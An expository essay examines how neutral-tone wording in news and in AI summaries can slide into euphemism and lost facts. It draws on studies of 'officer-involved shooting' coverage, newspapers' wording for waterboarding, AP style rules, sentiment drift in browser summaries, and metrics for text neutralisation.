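# When optimizing for neutral tone produces euphemism and lost information

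## What neutral tone, euphemism and lost information are

A neutral tone is wording that does not show the writer's feelings or judgement about the subject. News agencies and encyclopedias have long aimed for it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now often write in it too, because the companies that build them instruct or train them to. Much of what these programs write is summary, and many readers of a summary never open the original. If the summary leaves out facts along with the original's anger or fear, those readers are unlikely to notice.

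Take an invented event, in three versions:

- Charged: "Trigger-happy cops gunned down a helpless man as he fled."
- Plain: "Police officers shot dead an unarmed man as he ran away."
- Euphemistic: "A man died after an officer-involved incident."

The plain and euphemistic versions are both calm. Neither contains an insult or any hint of what the writer thinks of the police. But a reader of the plain version knows who fired, that the shooting killed the man, that he was unarmed and that he was running away. A reader of the euphemistic version knows only that a man is dead and that an officer had something to do with an incident beforehand. The officer may have shot him, hit him with a patrol car or tried to revive him. The word "after" gives only the order of events, not the cause.

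This happens in real news reports. The Columbia Journalism Review article *Stop using ‘officer-involved shooting’* (2020) quotes a New York Times report from March 2020 in which an armed man "died on Sunday after an officer-involved shooting". It also quotes an Associated Press report from that July, which keeps a calm tone while reporting that a Wisconsin police officer "shot and killed" a man.

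### Facts, attitude and reported feelings

The charged version mixes facts with the writer's attitude. The facts are that police shot a man, that he was fleeing and that he died. The writer's contempt for the officers and pity for the man come through in charged wording, meaning words that express feeling or judgement as well as describing something. To write neutrally, a writer removes the attitude and keeps the facts. Researchers call this kind of rewriting neutralizing, and the plain version shows that it can work while losing very little information. The plain version is even more informative in one respect, since a reader could check "unarmed" but could not really check "helpless".

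The one doubtful loss is "trigger-happy", an insult that includes the accusation that the officers fired too readily. A careful neutral writer with evidence for this would give the evidence, such as that the first shot came two seconds after the officers arrived. If there is no evidence, the reader loses nothing when the word is removed.

Texts can also describe the feelings of the people in the story, though none of the three versions does. Suppose the source continued, "His sister, who saw it happen, screamed at the officers." The emotion in that sentence is the sister's, and her screaming is as much a fact of that afternoon as the shot. A summarizer that drops the sentence for sounding emotional leaves out part of what happened without making the summary more neutral.

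In *An Account of Opinion Implicatures*, Wiebe and Deng (2014) distinguish words that describe someone's state of mind from words that express the writer's own attitude. A reporter who writes that Japan is "eager" for a sign from the American president is describing Japan's attitude, while a reporter who calls a plan "ill-conceived" is giving their own. Wiebe and Deng also caution that although "war" has unpleasant associations, a writer who uses it for actual fighting expresses no attitude by it. "Shot dead" can be neutral in the same way.

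Much of the software that detects emotion in text ignores whose emotion it is. Bostan, Kim and Klinger (2019) tried to fix this in *GoodNewsEveryone*, a collection of 5,000 news headlines labeled with who feels what, toward whom and why. In one headline, a couple "infuriated officials" by landing a helicopter in a nature reserve, so the anger is the officials'. If the headline had also called the couple cheerful, a program that looks for emotion words would have found anger and joy but had no way to tell who felt which.

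Journalists constantly rely on the distinction between reporting other people's emotions and expressing their own. Wahl-Jorgensen (2013), in *The strategic ritual of emotionality*, analysed Pulitzer Prize-winning articles from 1995 to 2011 and found them heavy with emotion, which the reporters "outsource" to the people they write about. *The key to writing a Pulitzer Prize-winning story* (The Conversation, 2017), which presents this line of research to general readers, gives worried investors, frightened children and anxious parents as typical cases. The emotional language never described the journalist. A rewrite that deleted all emotion words would remove the fact that the children were frightened as well as any sneers from the writer.

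Still, the distinction is harder to make than the invented example suggests, because people naturally confuse bad news with a negative opinion. In *Sentiment Analysis in the News*, Balahur, Steinberger and colleagues (2013) asked people to label the opinions in quotations from news articles, and at first the labellers agreed less than half the time. Agreement rose to 60% when the team told them to judge only the opinion about the person or thing under discussion, and not whether the news itself was good or bad. It averaged 81% across 1,592 quotations after the team also told them not to use background knowledge or interpretation.

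*Towards Target-dependent Sentiment Classification in News Articles* (2021) reports, from a close reading of examples, that a key way for news writers to express sentiment about someone is to describe what that person did. This causes the muddle, and no instruction removes it entirely. The plain version of the shooting contains no word of blame, but it will still make many readers think badly of the officers, and a writer could remove that impression only by leaving out the shooting.

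### How a calm sentence loses facts

Softening is any change that makes an event sound less serious than it does in the source. It has several common forms, which overlap a good deal.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Euphemism | A milder or vaguer expression in place of a direct one for something unpleasant | "let go" for "fired" |
| Agent deletion | Grammar that leaves out who performed an action | "a man was killed" |
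| Hedging | Words that weaken a claim | "officers may have shot a man", where the source had no doubt |
| Vagueness | Wording that fits many different events | "an incident" for "a shooting" |
| Omission | Leaving a fact out altogether | "officers shot dead a man", without "unarmed" |

The euphemistic version of the shooting does all of these except hedge, in seven words. "Died" leaves out the killer. "Incident" could mean anything from a gunfight to a fall on the stairs. The sentence also omits that the man was unarmed and tried to run.

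A hedge such as "reportedly" softens a claim only when it adds doubt that the source did not express. If the source itself was unsure, the hedge is information, and a summary that dropped it would mislead readers by making the claim seem more certain than it was in the source.

Omission is the hardest of these to catch because every summary leaves things out. "Officers shot dead a man" contains no euphemism, and a reader would have to check the source to learn that the word "unarmed" had been dropped. Balahur and colleagues note that journalists who avoid openly positive or negative vocabulary may still express an opinion by omitting some facts and highlighting others.

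### When a euphemism hides something

Euphemisms are not always a problem. *When Semantic Overlap Is Not Enough* (Biyik, Barak and colleagues, 2026) describes them as softening a harsh or taboo expression while preserving its intended meaning, and many do. According to CJR's *Exit lines* (2013), "passed away" is the standard phrase in paid obituaries, which families and funeral homes write. It spares the bereaved a blunt word, and readers still understand that the person died. *CATs are Fuzzy PETs* (2022), which presents a collection of English euphemisms in context, describes both this polite use and another, in which speakers play down a threat or try to hide the truth, for example by saying "armed conflict" instead of "war".

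The harmless cases are those where readers can recover the direct meaning, which is fairly simple to test. In *FEED PETs*, Lee, Shode and colleagues (2023) gave six people with linguistic training 188 short texts, each with one expression marked, and asked them to replace it with something more direct. For "passed away", everyone wrote "died" or "dead". For "freedom fighters", in a sentence about Indians who fought the British, the answers ranged from "reformers" through "revolutionaries" to "terrorists". Lee and colleagues then used software to compare the replacements, settled borderline cases by hand, and called an expression vague if its replacements differed widely in meaning.

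By this test, 975 of the 1,383 euphemistic examples in their collection were clear and 408 were vague, though I would not rely heavily on that ratio.

The labels come from one example of each expression, and the team applied them to every other use of it, which they admit is a strong assumption. Most of the expressions are also old and familiar, but a phrase that a writer or a program has just coined has had no time to become clear.

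Readers can also agree on what a summary means and still miss information that was in the source. Suppose a summary of the shooting reads "A man passed away after an encounter with police." Every reader will understand that he died, but "passed away" replaces a verb that gave the cause of death. Detecting this loss requires comparing what readers learn from the summary with what the source contained.

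Some writers choose such wording on purpose. The University of Waterloo's *The truth about doublespeak* describes research, with Alexander Walker as lead author, in which people judged actions more favourably when they were described in agreeable terms, such as "enhanced interrogation" instead of "torture". Such substitutions let a speaker sway opinion without the damage to reputation that comes with lying. But writers can also soften their wording without trying to sway anyone. According to a JSTOR Daily essay excerpted in ArtsJournal's *The Ethics Of Euphemism In News Reporting* (2020), the "desire to sound neutral, objective, and authoritative" can push journalists toward oblique wording even when the facts are beyond dispute. The reader loses the same facts whether the wording comes from a deceptive writer, a tactful one or software.

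Neutrality doesn't require euphemism or lost information. Wikipedia's Manual of Style, in *Words to watch*, tells editors to remove vague expressions as well as flattering and disparaging ones. *Forbidden Words* (2006), a book about taboo language, describes the choices as being deliberately rude, straight-talking and sweet-talking. An instruction to stay calm rules out rudeness but allows either of the others, and sweet-talking is often the safer choice if all the complaints are about tone.

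### The systems involved

A summarizer is a system that turns a long text into a short one. Today it is usually a language model that writes new sentences instead of copying them from the source. It can soften the text when it selects facts or when it rewords them.

A sentiment classifier is a program that gives a text a sentiment score, which is either a label (positive, negative or neutral) or a number on a scale from negative to positive. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) used a classifier trained on more than six million news posts on Facebook. The classifier labels a text as negative if the language conveys emotions such as sadness or anger, or contains insults, sarcasm or strongly critical judgements. On a sample of 25 articles and their 75 summaries, its labels matched a human labeller's 85% of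 the time.

The team asked GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model, how much anger and how much fear a report expressed. Their instructions for rating political slant tell the model to disregard the views of people the author only quotes. The instructions for anger and fear don't include this, so the model can count a quoted sister's anger the same way as a columnist's own.

Euphemisms expose another weakness of sentiment scores. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work in which euphemisms generally lowered the negative sentiment that software found in a text. "Shot dead" may well score as more negative than "died after an incident", so anyone who treats a lower negative score as an improvement could end up preferring the sentence with fewer facts.

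A reward model is a program that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. It learns from many comparisons in which graders, usually people, chose between two answers to the same request. Its score reflects accuracy and completeness only to the extent that the graders noticed and cared about them.

Preference training uses such comparisons to change how a language model writes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. With either method, if graders regularly picked the calmer of two summaries without checking them against the source, the model would learn to write calmly but not to keep details such as "unarmed".

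### Two claims

The evidence that AI summaries are calmer than their sources is much stronger than the evidence that this calmer tone leaves readers knowing less, though the two claims are easy to conflate.

There is good evidence that the summaries are calmer than their sources, at least for news. Xia and colleagues collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 American political articles from the built-in assistants of three web browsers. Averaged across the browsers, 34.8% of negative articles got a less negative summary, 56.1% of angry articles got a less angry one, and 21.2% of fearful articles got a less fearful one. The opposite shift was rarer, with 8.8% of articles without negativity getting a negative summary, 2.3% of those without anger getting an angry one, and 11.7% of those without fear getting a fearful one. A systematic difference of this kind between sources and a model's versions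 of them is called sentiment drift.

It is much less clear whether the drift makes readers lose information. Xia and colleagues point out that emotional tone can convey how important or urgent an event is, which gives some reason to suspect a loss. But none of their eleven measures counts the facts that a summary left out. Their accuracy score measures faithfulness, the degree to which the source supports what the summary contains, so "A man died after an officer-involved incident" would pass when checked against a full account of the shooting. They also did not test what readers took away. Detecting a loss would require listing the facts in the source and checking which survive, or asking people who have read only the summary what they think happened.

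## How news wording hides who did what

The best evidence on whether calm wording keeps facts from readers comes from news written by journalists, who reported killings in a neutral tone long before software did. Researchers have identified which sentence patterns leave out the killer, how often broadcasters use them, and how readers describe the event after reading them.

### The devices

The sentence "A police officer killed a man" gives who acted, then the act, then who died. A writer who wants softer wording, or is just in a hurry, can change it in several ways.

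The passive sentence "A man was killed by a police officer" still includes all the information, but it moves the officer to the end, where readers may pay him less attention.

The writer can then drop the last four words and still have a complete sentence, "A man was killed." This is the simplest form of agent deletion. *Officer-Involved*, by the economists Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues (2025), quotes an American news broadcast in which "the 45-year-old man was shot after he refused to drop a knife". Viewers learned what the man had done wrong but not who shot him.

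An intransitive verb, which takes no object, can describe a killing without implying a killer. "A man was killed" implies that somebody or something killed him, while "A man died" would be just as true of a heart attack. The writer can't make the officer the subject without changing the verb, because "the officer died the man" is ungrammatical. Broadcasters usually add some context, as in "The man has died after a shootout with police officers in St. Louis", and leave viewers to infer the cause.

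Nominalization means turning a verb into a noun, such as "shoot" into "shooting". The verb's subject and object show who shot whom, but the noun needs neither, and the linguist Claire Moore-Cantwell told CJR that English has no smooth way to fit both into a noun phrase. "Officer-involved shooting" mentions an officer, but as Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues (2024) point out in a manuscript of their article, the officer could have fired or been hit. "Police shooting" has the same problem, and neither phrase indicates that anyone died.

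The last device is a vague noun such as "incident", which writers often include where it adds no information. HuffPost's *Major Media Outlets Can’t Stop Describing Police Violence As ‘Officer-Involved’ Incidents* quotes the title of a December 2021 Los Angeles police statement, "North Hollywood Officer Involved Shooting Incident in North Hollywood". An officer had fired a rifle in a clothing store, killing a man who was holding a bicycle lock. The gunfire also went through a wall and killed a 14-year-old girl who was hiding in a dressing room with her mother.

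The department's tweet about the same deaths combines several of these devices. In it, a shooting "occurred", then "one of the officer's rounds penetrated a wall", and then officers found a girl "who was struck by gunfire". A patient reader can work out that the officer shot her, but the officer is never the subject of a verb for shooting, and the subject of "penetrated" is the bullet.

Each of these forms can be appropriate. "A man was shot last night" is the right sentence when nobody knows who shot him. So a high count of passives in crime news proves very little, and anyone who wants to show that journalists protect the police needs something to compare it with.

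### Police killings on American television

Moreno-Medina and colleagues compared how American television news covered killings by police and gun homicides by civilians. They searched closed captions from more than 900 local and national stations, from 2013 to 2019, for police killings listed in the Mapping Police Violence database and homicides listed in the Gun Violence Archive. They counted a story if it gave the victim's name or the address and aired within a week of the death. For homicides by civilians, the story also had to name a suspect, so that the journalist could have written "X killed Y" in either kind of story. This left 192,944 stories about 5,759 killings by police and 7,943 homicides by civilians.

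Software then coded the 466,636 sentences that described the deaths. One program found all the words that referred to the same person, including pronouns. Another identified who did what to whom in each sentence with a verb such as "kill", "shoot" or "die". The team marked a sentence as obfuscating if it had a passive verb, a missing agent, an intransitive verb or a nominalization.

About 36% of the sentences on police killings had at least one of these, against 29% for civilian killings. When the team compared coverage by the same station and adjusted for the victim's age, sex and race, the gap was 7 percentage points, which makes obfuscation about 25% more common for police killings. The gap grew to 12 points, or about 40%, in the first sentence of a story, which viewers are most likely to notice. It barely changed when the team removed domestic violence cases, or when they gave every victim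 equal weight to keep a few famous cases from dominating.

Much of the gap comes from passive verbs, the mildest device, which appeared in 22% of sentences about police killings and 17% of those about civilian killings. The more serious forms, which leave the killer out of the sentence, appeared in 27% and 25%. This small difference was also larger in opening sentences, at 7 points after adjustment. Coding each sentence separately also overstates how much viewers missed. If a newsreader begins "Police shot and killed a man tonight" and adds "He died at the scene", the second sentence counts as obfuscating, although viewers already know who killed him. The results for opening sentences are better evidence because they avoid most of this problem.

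The team found much the same pattern in about 49,000 newspaper stories. The one exception was nominalization, which newspapers used more for civilian killings.

Television stations softened their wording most when the facts looked worst for the police. The gap in softened wording between police and civilian killings was 13 points when the dead person had no reported weapon and 6 points when they had one. The gap was also larger when body-camera footage existed and when the victim had not been fleeing. Moreno-Medina and colleagues suggest that someone may be choosing the wording strategically, but note that these cases could differ in other ways.

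The stations do not seem to be choosing this wording. The gap was about the same whatever a station's political slant, and whether or not it was owned by Sinclair, a conservative broadcaster. It was larger in Democratic areas, but not by a statistically significant amount. Slant does affect which facts journalists pick. Ziems and Yang (2021), who studied 82,000 articles on 7,000 police killings, found that conservative outlets were more likely to mention a victim's criminal record and put more emphasis on weapons, while liberal ones focused more on systemic injustice. The two results are compatible because an editor can have strong views about which facts matter and still take the grammar from a press release.

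This wording most likely comes from police press releases. The team found official accounts from six police departments for 60 of the killings in the television data, and compared their grammar with that of the television stories. When a department left the killer out of more of its sentences, television stories about that killing tended to leave the killer out more as well, and stations in the same city followed the police wording most closely. The team compared different killings by the same department, so the result doesn't just reflect some cities having vaguer police and vaguer journalists. The sample is small, though, and the team calls the result suggestive.

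### What readers took from each version

To test whether the wording matters, Moreno-Medina and colleagues ran an online experiment in March 2022 with 2,402 American adults. Everyone read a five-sentence story about the same real killing, with the names removed. The team randomly varied the grammar, including in the opening sentence, and asked whether the officer was morally responsible and whether he should face penalties. Participants then retold the story in their own words. Two assistants, who did not know which version each person had read, checked half the retellings for a clear statement that an officer had shot or killed the man.

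| Opening sentence | Held the officer morally responsible | Retold it as police shooting or killing the man |
|---|---|---|
| "A police officer killed a 52-year-old man" | 72% | 92% |
| "A 52-year-old man was killed by a police officer" | 70% | 91% |
| "A 52-year-old man was killed in an officer-involved shooting" | 66% | 90% |
| "A 52-year-old man died in an officer-involved shooting" | 61% | 76% |

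The passive with "by a police officer" significantly changed only the grammar of the retellings. This matters for the television results, where this mildest device has the widest gap. Taken together, the two versions that never state outright that an officer did the killing lowered the share of people who held the officer responsible by 9 points, support for departmental penalties by 7% and support for legal penalties by 8%. They also cut the share of a possible $100 donation that people would give to a police reform group by 2.5 points.

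Half of the stories included a clause saying that the man "was reportedly armed". This lowered the share holding the officer responsible by 9 points, the same drop as leaving out the killer. The clause also reduced support for penalties by about a fifth, a much larger effect than the omission had.

The last two rows of the table show different effects. People who read "was killed in an officer-involved shooting" knew as well as anyone that the police had killed the man, but they blamed the officer somewhat less. Defenders of the phrase could reasonably reply that the experiment doesn't show which level of blame was correct. That reply doesn't apply to "died in an officer-involved shooting", because some readers missed the fact itself. When only "was killed" in the opening sentence was changed to "died", about one reader in six who would otherwise have said that police shot or killed the man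 no longer did so.

Readers also tended to repeat the wording when they retold the story. Of those who read the active version, 73% used the active voice, 35 percentage points more than those who read "died". They retold it only a few minutes after reading, so the effect may not last.

The result for unarmed victims is weaker than the article's abstract suggests. No version of the story called the man unarmed, but half did not mention a weapon. Among people who read those, 80% blamed the officer after the active version. That figure was 12 points lower when the story named no killer and 15 points lower when it said the man "died". The effects were smaller when the story mentioned a weapon, but this difference was not statistically significant. The experiment is therefore consistent with the idea that wording matters more for unarmed victims, but does not establish it.

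The published article adds that caveat to the working paper, Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues (2022), and keeps the same main comparison and experiment. It also changes the share of civilian-killing sentences with no explicit agent from 13.5% to 24.8%. The earlier figure can't have been right, because sentences with a deleted agent made up 15% by themselves. With the new figure, sentences with no explicit agent are 14% more common for police killings, instead of 19%. The published article also adds the analysis of newspapers and the comparison with police reports. Without these, the working paper could show when journalists softened their wording but not where that wording came from.

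The survey analysis is the weakest part of the study. It found that Americans supported police funding more just after vaguer local coverage of a killing, but the researchers could not tell whether respondents had watched any of that coverage.

### When newspapers stopped writing "torture"

Deleting an agent usually removes an undisputed fact. Newsrooms also argue about what to call an act, sometimes when everyone agrees on what happened. Four Harvard students (Desai, Pineda and colleagues, 2010) studied one such case in *Torture at Times*. They searched the four highest-circulation American newspapers for waterboarding and its older names, such as "the water cure". They defined waterboarding as deliberately making someone feel they are drowning, for example by pouring water over a cloth on the face. They coded 668 articles by what the newspaper called the practice in its own voice, and counted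 quotations from critics separately.

The Iraq war and the abuses at Abu Ghraib prison made American waterboarding a major story in 2004. The table gives the share of news articles that called waterboarding torture, or clearly implied that it was, before and after that. The last two columns cover all the years studied.

| Newspaper | Earlier articles | Later articles | Another country responsible | United States responsible |
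|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 81.5% (1931–1999) | 1.4% (2002–2008) | 85% | 8% |
| Los Angeles Times | 96.3% (1935–2001) | 4.8% (2006–2008) | 91% | 11% |

The Wall Street Journal called waterboarding torture in 1 of 63 news articles from 2005 to 2008, and that article was about East Germany. USA Today never did in its 18 articles. The New York Times most often replaced the word with an adjective that carried no clear moral judgement, such as "harsh" or "controversial". It used such adjectives in none of its 54 earlier articles and in 45.5% of the later ones.

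The two comparisons in the table overlap, because much of the coverage of American waterboarding comes from the later period. Desai and colleagues' own data don't support their claim that newspapers recognized the practice as torture for "nearly a century". From 1901 to 1925, when the news was about the American war in the Philippines, the New York Times called it torture in only 10 of 84 articles. That makes the change after 2004 look less like a break with tradition, but it strengthens the suspicion that the label depended on who was using the practice.

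How much information readers lost depends on what replaced the word "torture". An article that dropped the word but explained that interrogators poured water over a prisoner's covered face would have given readers more information than the label did, while one that referred only to "harsh interrogation" would have given them much less. The study did not separate these cases well, because its category for articles that gave no judgement included both those that described the procedure and those that only named it.

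### What the style rules require

The Associated Press (AP), whose stylebook many American newsrooms follow, firmly opposes the phrase "officer-involved". According to HuffPost, AP listed it as an example of jargon in 2017 and gave it a separate entry in August 2020, the day after a police officer in Kenosha, Wisconsin, shot Jacob Blake. In that entry, AP tells journalists to "avoid this vague jargon" and be specific about what happened. If the police use the phrase, journalists should ask how the officer was involved and who did the shooting. If the police won't answer, the story should state that the information is missing. Paula Froke, then the stylebook's editor, told HuffPost that "avoid" pretty much means "don't use", although she allowed the phrase in a headline when space is short and editors can't find a good alternative.

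The National Association of Black Journalists adopted a similar rule. In an entry added to its style guide, the association calls the phrase "nonspecific, misleading police jargon" when police have fired a weapon.

AP also discourages euphemism outside police coverage. Legal Insurrection's *More Associated Press Woke Word Policing In New Style Guide Changes*, a hostile account from a conservative blog, quotes AP's advice against "unhoused" for homeless people. AP's editors had objected that the word "sounds like jargon or a euphemism". ACES's *AP announces stylebook changes; “healthcare” tops list* (2026) reports that AP also revised its guidance for the 2026 edition on "accident", a word that can suggest nobody was at fault.

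AP's rule on "officer-involved" has not worked very well. HuffPost and the Garrison Project, a journalism organization, searched about 136,000 newspaper articles on deaths and injuries caused by police. The phrase appeared in 5% of them in 2000, 15% in 2013 and between 17% and 20% in early 2020. It then fell to low single digits, but the fall began with the murder of George Floyd in May 2020, three months before AP's entry. The many other articles about the police at that time would have lowered the percentage anyway. By August 2021 it was back to 8%. These figures include quotations from officials, which AP's rule would not necessarily forbid.

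Under the BBC's editorial guidelines, journalists should use "terrorist" only when attributing it to someone else, and should prefer words for what the person did, such as "bomber" or "gunman". This rule keeps information quite well, though critics often call it timid. "A gunman killed twelve people in a market" gives readers more information than "a terrorist attacked a market". Unlike the phrase "officer-involved", which only removes a fact, the rule has journalists replace a judgement with a fact.

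### Does the wish to sound objective cause the euphemism?

Wesley Lowery, a Pulitzer Prize-winning reporter, blamed "neutral objectivity" for clunky euphemisms like "officer-involved shooting" in a June 2020 New York Times opinion article that HuffPost and CJR both quote. He argued that moral clarity and good grammar both call for "the police shot someone". Current Affairs' *How the AP Stylebook Warps Reality to Serve Power* argues more broadly that AP's claim to neutrality disguises a defence of the status quo, on policing among other subjects.

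The history of the phrase only partly supports Lowery. CJR found what is probably its first use in an American newspaper, a 1972 quotation from a homicide detective in Long Beach, California. By 1974 the Los Angeles police had an "Officer-Involved-Shootings Section". Police invented the term, and journalists later stopped putting it in quotation marks. This history and the match between police reports and television grammar suggest that journalists get much of this wording by copying police. A wish to sound official or impartial may make them more willing to copy, but nobody has measured that. AP, whose business depends on appearing neutral, tells its reporters to write who did the shooting. For this phrase at least, the problem is less AP's idea of neutrality than newsrooms that don't follow it.

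Journalists have three main defences of cautious wording, and they hold up in some cases and not in others.

One reason given for vague wording is that early facts are uncertain, which is often true, and the police may be the only source. The first police statement on George Floyd's death described medical distress during an arrest and left out the officer kneeling on Floyd's neck, according to Gateway Journalism Review. A careful reporter that night could not have written what we now know. But reporters should show uncertainty by writing "police said" or "police would not say who fired". The phrase "officer-involved shooting" doesn't tell readers that anything is in doubt.

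Vague wording can also be wrong. Los Angeles Magazine wrote that the girl in the clothing store was "killed by a stray bullet in a police shootout", although only the police had fired. CJR describes better wording from 1975. A police spokesman would confirm only a "police-involved shooting", but the Los Angeles Times opened its story with a sentence that, though passive, made clear that police had shot an unidentified man to death.

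Another defence is that labels prejudge the courts. A journalism textbook from NC State University tells students to call a victim "murdered" only after a conviction, which is sensible because murder is a legal finding about intent. The book also advises against saying that a defendant killed anyone before a conviction. That makes sense when the trial is about who did it, but much less sense for most police shootings, where the department agrees that its officer fired and the argument is about whether he was justified. "An officer shot and killed a man" leaves that argument open. So this defence justifies avoiding "murdered" and perhaps "torture", which has a legal definition, but it doesn't justify writing "died in an officer-involved shooting".

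The last defence is that an outlet has to keep the trust of people on all sides. The Society Pages reports, at second hand, that Bill Keller, then executive editor of the New York Times, argued that calling waterboarding "torture" would be taking sides. But the paper had used the word in most of its articles about waterboarding by other countries. The word became controversial when the Bush administration, whose interrogators were using the technique, contested the definition of torture. If a newspaper drops a word whenever a powerful party objects, that party controls its vocabulary, and readers on the other side have a good reason to stop trusting it. A rule that applies to everyone, like the BBC's, is much easier to defend. The Times could have avoided the word for all countries and described the procedure each time.

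### From news to summaries

Language models learn from text that includes news, so they may have picked up these habits too. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) uses this as its worked example. NLP is natural language processing, the field that builds software for handling text. The paper uses "erasure" to mean output that plays down a person, group or fact in a way that repeats an existing injustice.

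In the example, a system summarizes a news article about a police shooting and ends with "He then died in an officer-involved shooting." To decide whether this is erasure, Liu and colleagues first write a better alternative, "police officers shot and killed him", and identify what the original plays down, which is the role of the police. They then ask what the summary should have contained. For a summarizer this is normally whatever was in the source, so the system is not at fault for omitting a fact the article never gave. Finally, they ask whether the omission repeats a harmful pattern, citing journalists' long record of minimizing police violence.

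They adapted the sentence from earlier writing on news coverage, including the study by Moreno-Medina and colleagues, not from a real system's output. They measured nothing, but they hypothesize that systems trained on news reports and headlines would reproduce the pattern.

The hypothesis could be true in two ways, and a test would have to separate them. A summarizer might repeat "officer-involved shooting" because the article used it, much as the readers in the experiment repeated the grammar they had just read. By Liu and colleagues' standard, the summarizer would be at fault only if the article also made clear, perhaps further down, that police had fired. Or the article might state plainly that officers shot and killed a man, and the summarizer might replace that with the euphemism because the phrase appeared so often in its training data.

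## Why removing feeling from a text can remove facts

Language models may pick up euphemisms from the news they are trained on. Researchers have also built software to make text neutral, which required them to define neutrality precisely, through either training examples or a score. Under some of these definitions, a system can appear more neutral by leaving out facts.

### Learning from Wikipedia's editors

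Wikipedia requires a neutral point of view, and editors who change a sentence for that reason often say so in a note on the edit. In *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text*, Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2019) used these notes to find 423,823 such edits made between 2004 and 2019. After removing spelling corrections, edits to more than one sentence and other unsuitable cases, they had about 180,000 before-and-after pairs of sentences.

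The team sorted 500 of the pairs by hand. In 58%, the editor had replaced or removed wording that took a side. For example, one edit said a video game's play was "based on" another game rather than "pilfered from" it. Another 25% changed how believable a claim sounded, such as by replacing "revealing a vast world conspiracy" with "alleging" one. About 12% removed an assumption about a group of people, such as that every programmer is a man, and the rest were noise.

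Edits that change how believable a claim sounds pose the greatest risk to facts. If the author had exposed a real conspiracy, "alleging" would be an unjustified hedge. Pryzant and colleagues recognized this and suggested adding fact-checking, so that a system could detect when a claim it was about to weaken was true.

They trained two systems on the 53,803 training pairs in which the editor had changed or deleted a single word. In the first, a detector gives each word in a sentence a probability *p* that an editor would object to it. A second program represents each word as a list of numbers, *h*, and adds a fixed list *v* in proportion to that probability:

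h′ = h + p · v

The program then rewrites the sentence, copying most words, but it has learned to change or drop those with a lot of *v* mixed in. The other system finds and rewrites words in a single step, which makes it harder to see which words triggered the changes. In 76% of test sentences, the detector picked the word that the Wikipedia editor had changed, while paid human raters did so in 54%. But the detector's only input was the sentence and the article's general topic, so it could not check whether a harsh word was accurate.

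Other raters then compared the sentences before and after rewriting.

| Rewriting method | Bias compared with the original (−2 to 2, lower is less biased) | Change in meaning (0 = identical, 4 = totally different) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia editor's own edit | −0.55 | 1.13 |
| Deleting the suspect word | −0.32 | 1.11 |
| Separate detector and rewriter | −0.47 | 1.00 |
| Single-step system | −0.42 | 0.76 |

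The edits preserved meaning fairly well on average, though, surprisingly, the human editors changed it most. They may have removed facts, or the raters may have counted the loss of an insult as a change in meaning, which is reasonable, since "pilfered" and "based on" mean different things. The rating doesn't separate these two cases, and the raters' agreement on it was only fair. Still, the system with the separate detector removed more bias than the single-step one on all four kinds of text tested (Wikipedia, partisan books, news headlines and Donald Trump's speeches), and it also changed the meaning more each time.

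In one case, a Wikipedia editor changed "his exploitation of leased labor" to "his use of leased labor", but the software wrote "his actions of leased labor", which barely makes sense and leaves out that he used the workers.

Pryzant and colleagues also tried choosing which word the software would change. One sentence held a man responsible for an assassination and for "the Lapa massacre". When they selected "assassination", the software replaced it with "killing", which is calmer but still means that somebody died. When they selected "massacre", it produced "the Lapa incident". Because the researchers chose the word, this doesn't show that the software would have picked out "massacre" by itself. But it does show that a system trained on real neutrality edits can replace a word for mass killing with a vague one.

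### Scoring neutral news

In *Mitigating Media Bias through Neutral Article Generation*, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2021) worked with whole news stories rather than single sentences. Their systems read a left-wing and a right-wing article about the same event and wrote one neutral article. For 100 test events, annotators had marked the biased passages in the source articles. The first measure, BIAS, was the share of generated articles that still contained at least one marked passage.

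BIAS has an obvious flaw, which the team pointed out: random text unrelated to the event would get a perfect score. So they multiplied it by a measure of how much content survived:

NEUTRAL = ROUGE-1 recall × (1 − BIAS)

ROUGE-1 recall is the share of the words in a reference text that also appear in the generated text. The reference here was a centrist outlet's article on the same event.

One of the tested models showed why the score needed this term. It had learned to write summaries averaging about one sentence, and it had the lowest BIAS of all, at 6%. But it recovered only 7.79% of the reference's words, so its NEUTRAL score was 7.32. The best model had a BIAS of 23% but recovered 46.86% of the words, for a score of 36.08.

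The recall term penalizes a system that writes almost nothing, but barely penalizes one that drops a crucial word. Suppose a 400-word reference includes the word "unarmed" once. If the best model removed the last marked passage from one article, its NEUTRAL score would rise by about 0.47 points, while losing "unarmed" in the process would lower the score by only about 0.002.

The marked passages also included informational bias, meaning tangential or speculative material that may sway readers. Lee and colleagues found that most of the bias the models removed was of this kind, while slanted word choice mostly survived. The models therefore became more neutral mainly by leaving material out. The team suggested that this was easier because biased information often appears in only one of two opposing articles. That is often true, but exclusive reporting also appears in only one article.

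The team praised one output as more neutral because it described a plan to "address" gun violence, where another had "curb". But to curb violence is to reduce it, and a plan can address violence without reducing it. The output they preferred did, however, report that a gunman had killed 20 people, which the other left out.

### Does the NeuS score penalize "killed"?

A later benchmark, from Lee, Bang and colleagues (2022), in *NeuS*, covers 3,564 news events. Each has a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing article, plus a neutral summary written by experts at AllSides, a website that compares news coverage. The benchmark measures slant by counting emotional words, using a dictionary that rates how pleasant a word is (valence) and how intense it is (arousal). The calculation has four steps:

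1. Remove every word of the generated summary that also appears in the expert summary.
2. From what remains, keep only the clearly positive words (valence above 0.65) and the clearly negative ones (below 0.35).
3. Add up the arousal ratings of those words.
4. Average the totals over all the test events. Lower is better.

Because of the first step, a system loses no points for writing "killed" if the expert also used the word. An ordinary sentiment score makes no such exception. Lee and colleagues give "riot" as their example, and they note that even a neutral report of a terrorist attack or a deadly drone strike will sound negative.

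However, the exemption applies to matching words, not matching facts. If the expert wrote "shot dead" and the system wrote "killed", the system would be penalized for reporting the same death, assuming the dictionary rates "killed" as clearly negative. The measure also penalizes a system for being more emotional than the expert but never for being less so, and an empty summary gets a perfect score of zero. Because the third step is a sum rather than an average, cutting a sentence can lower the score but never raise it.

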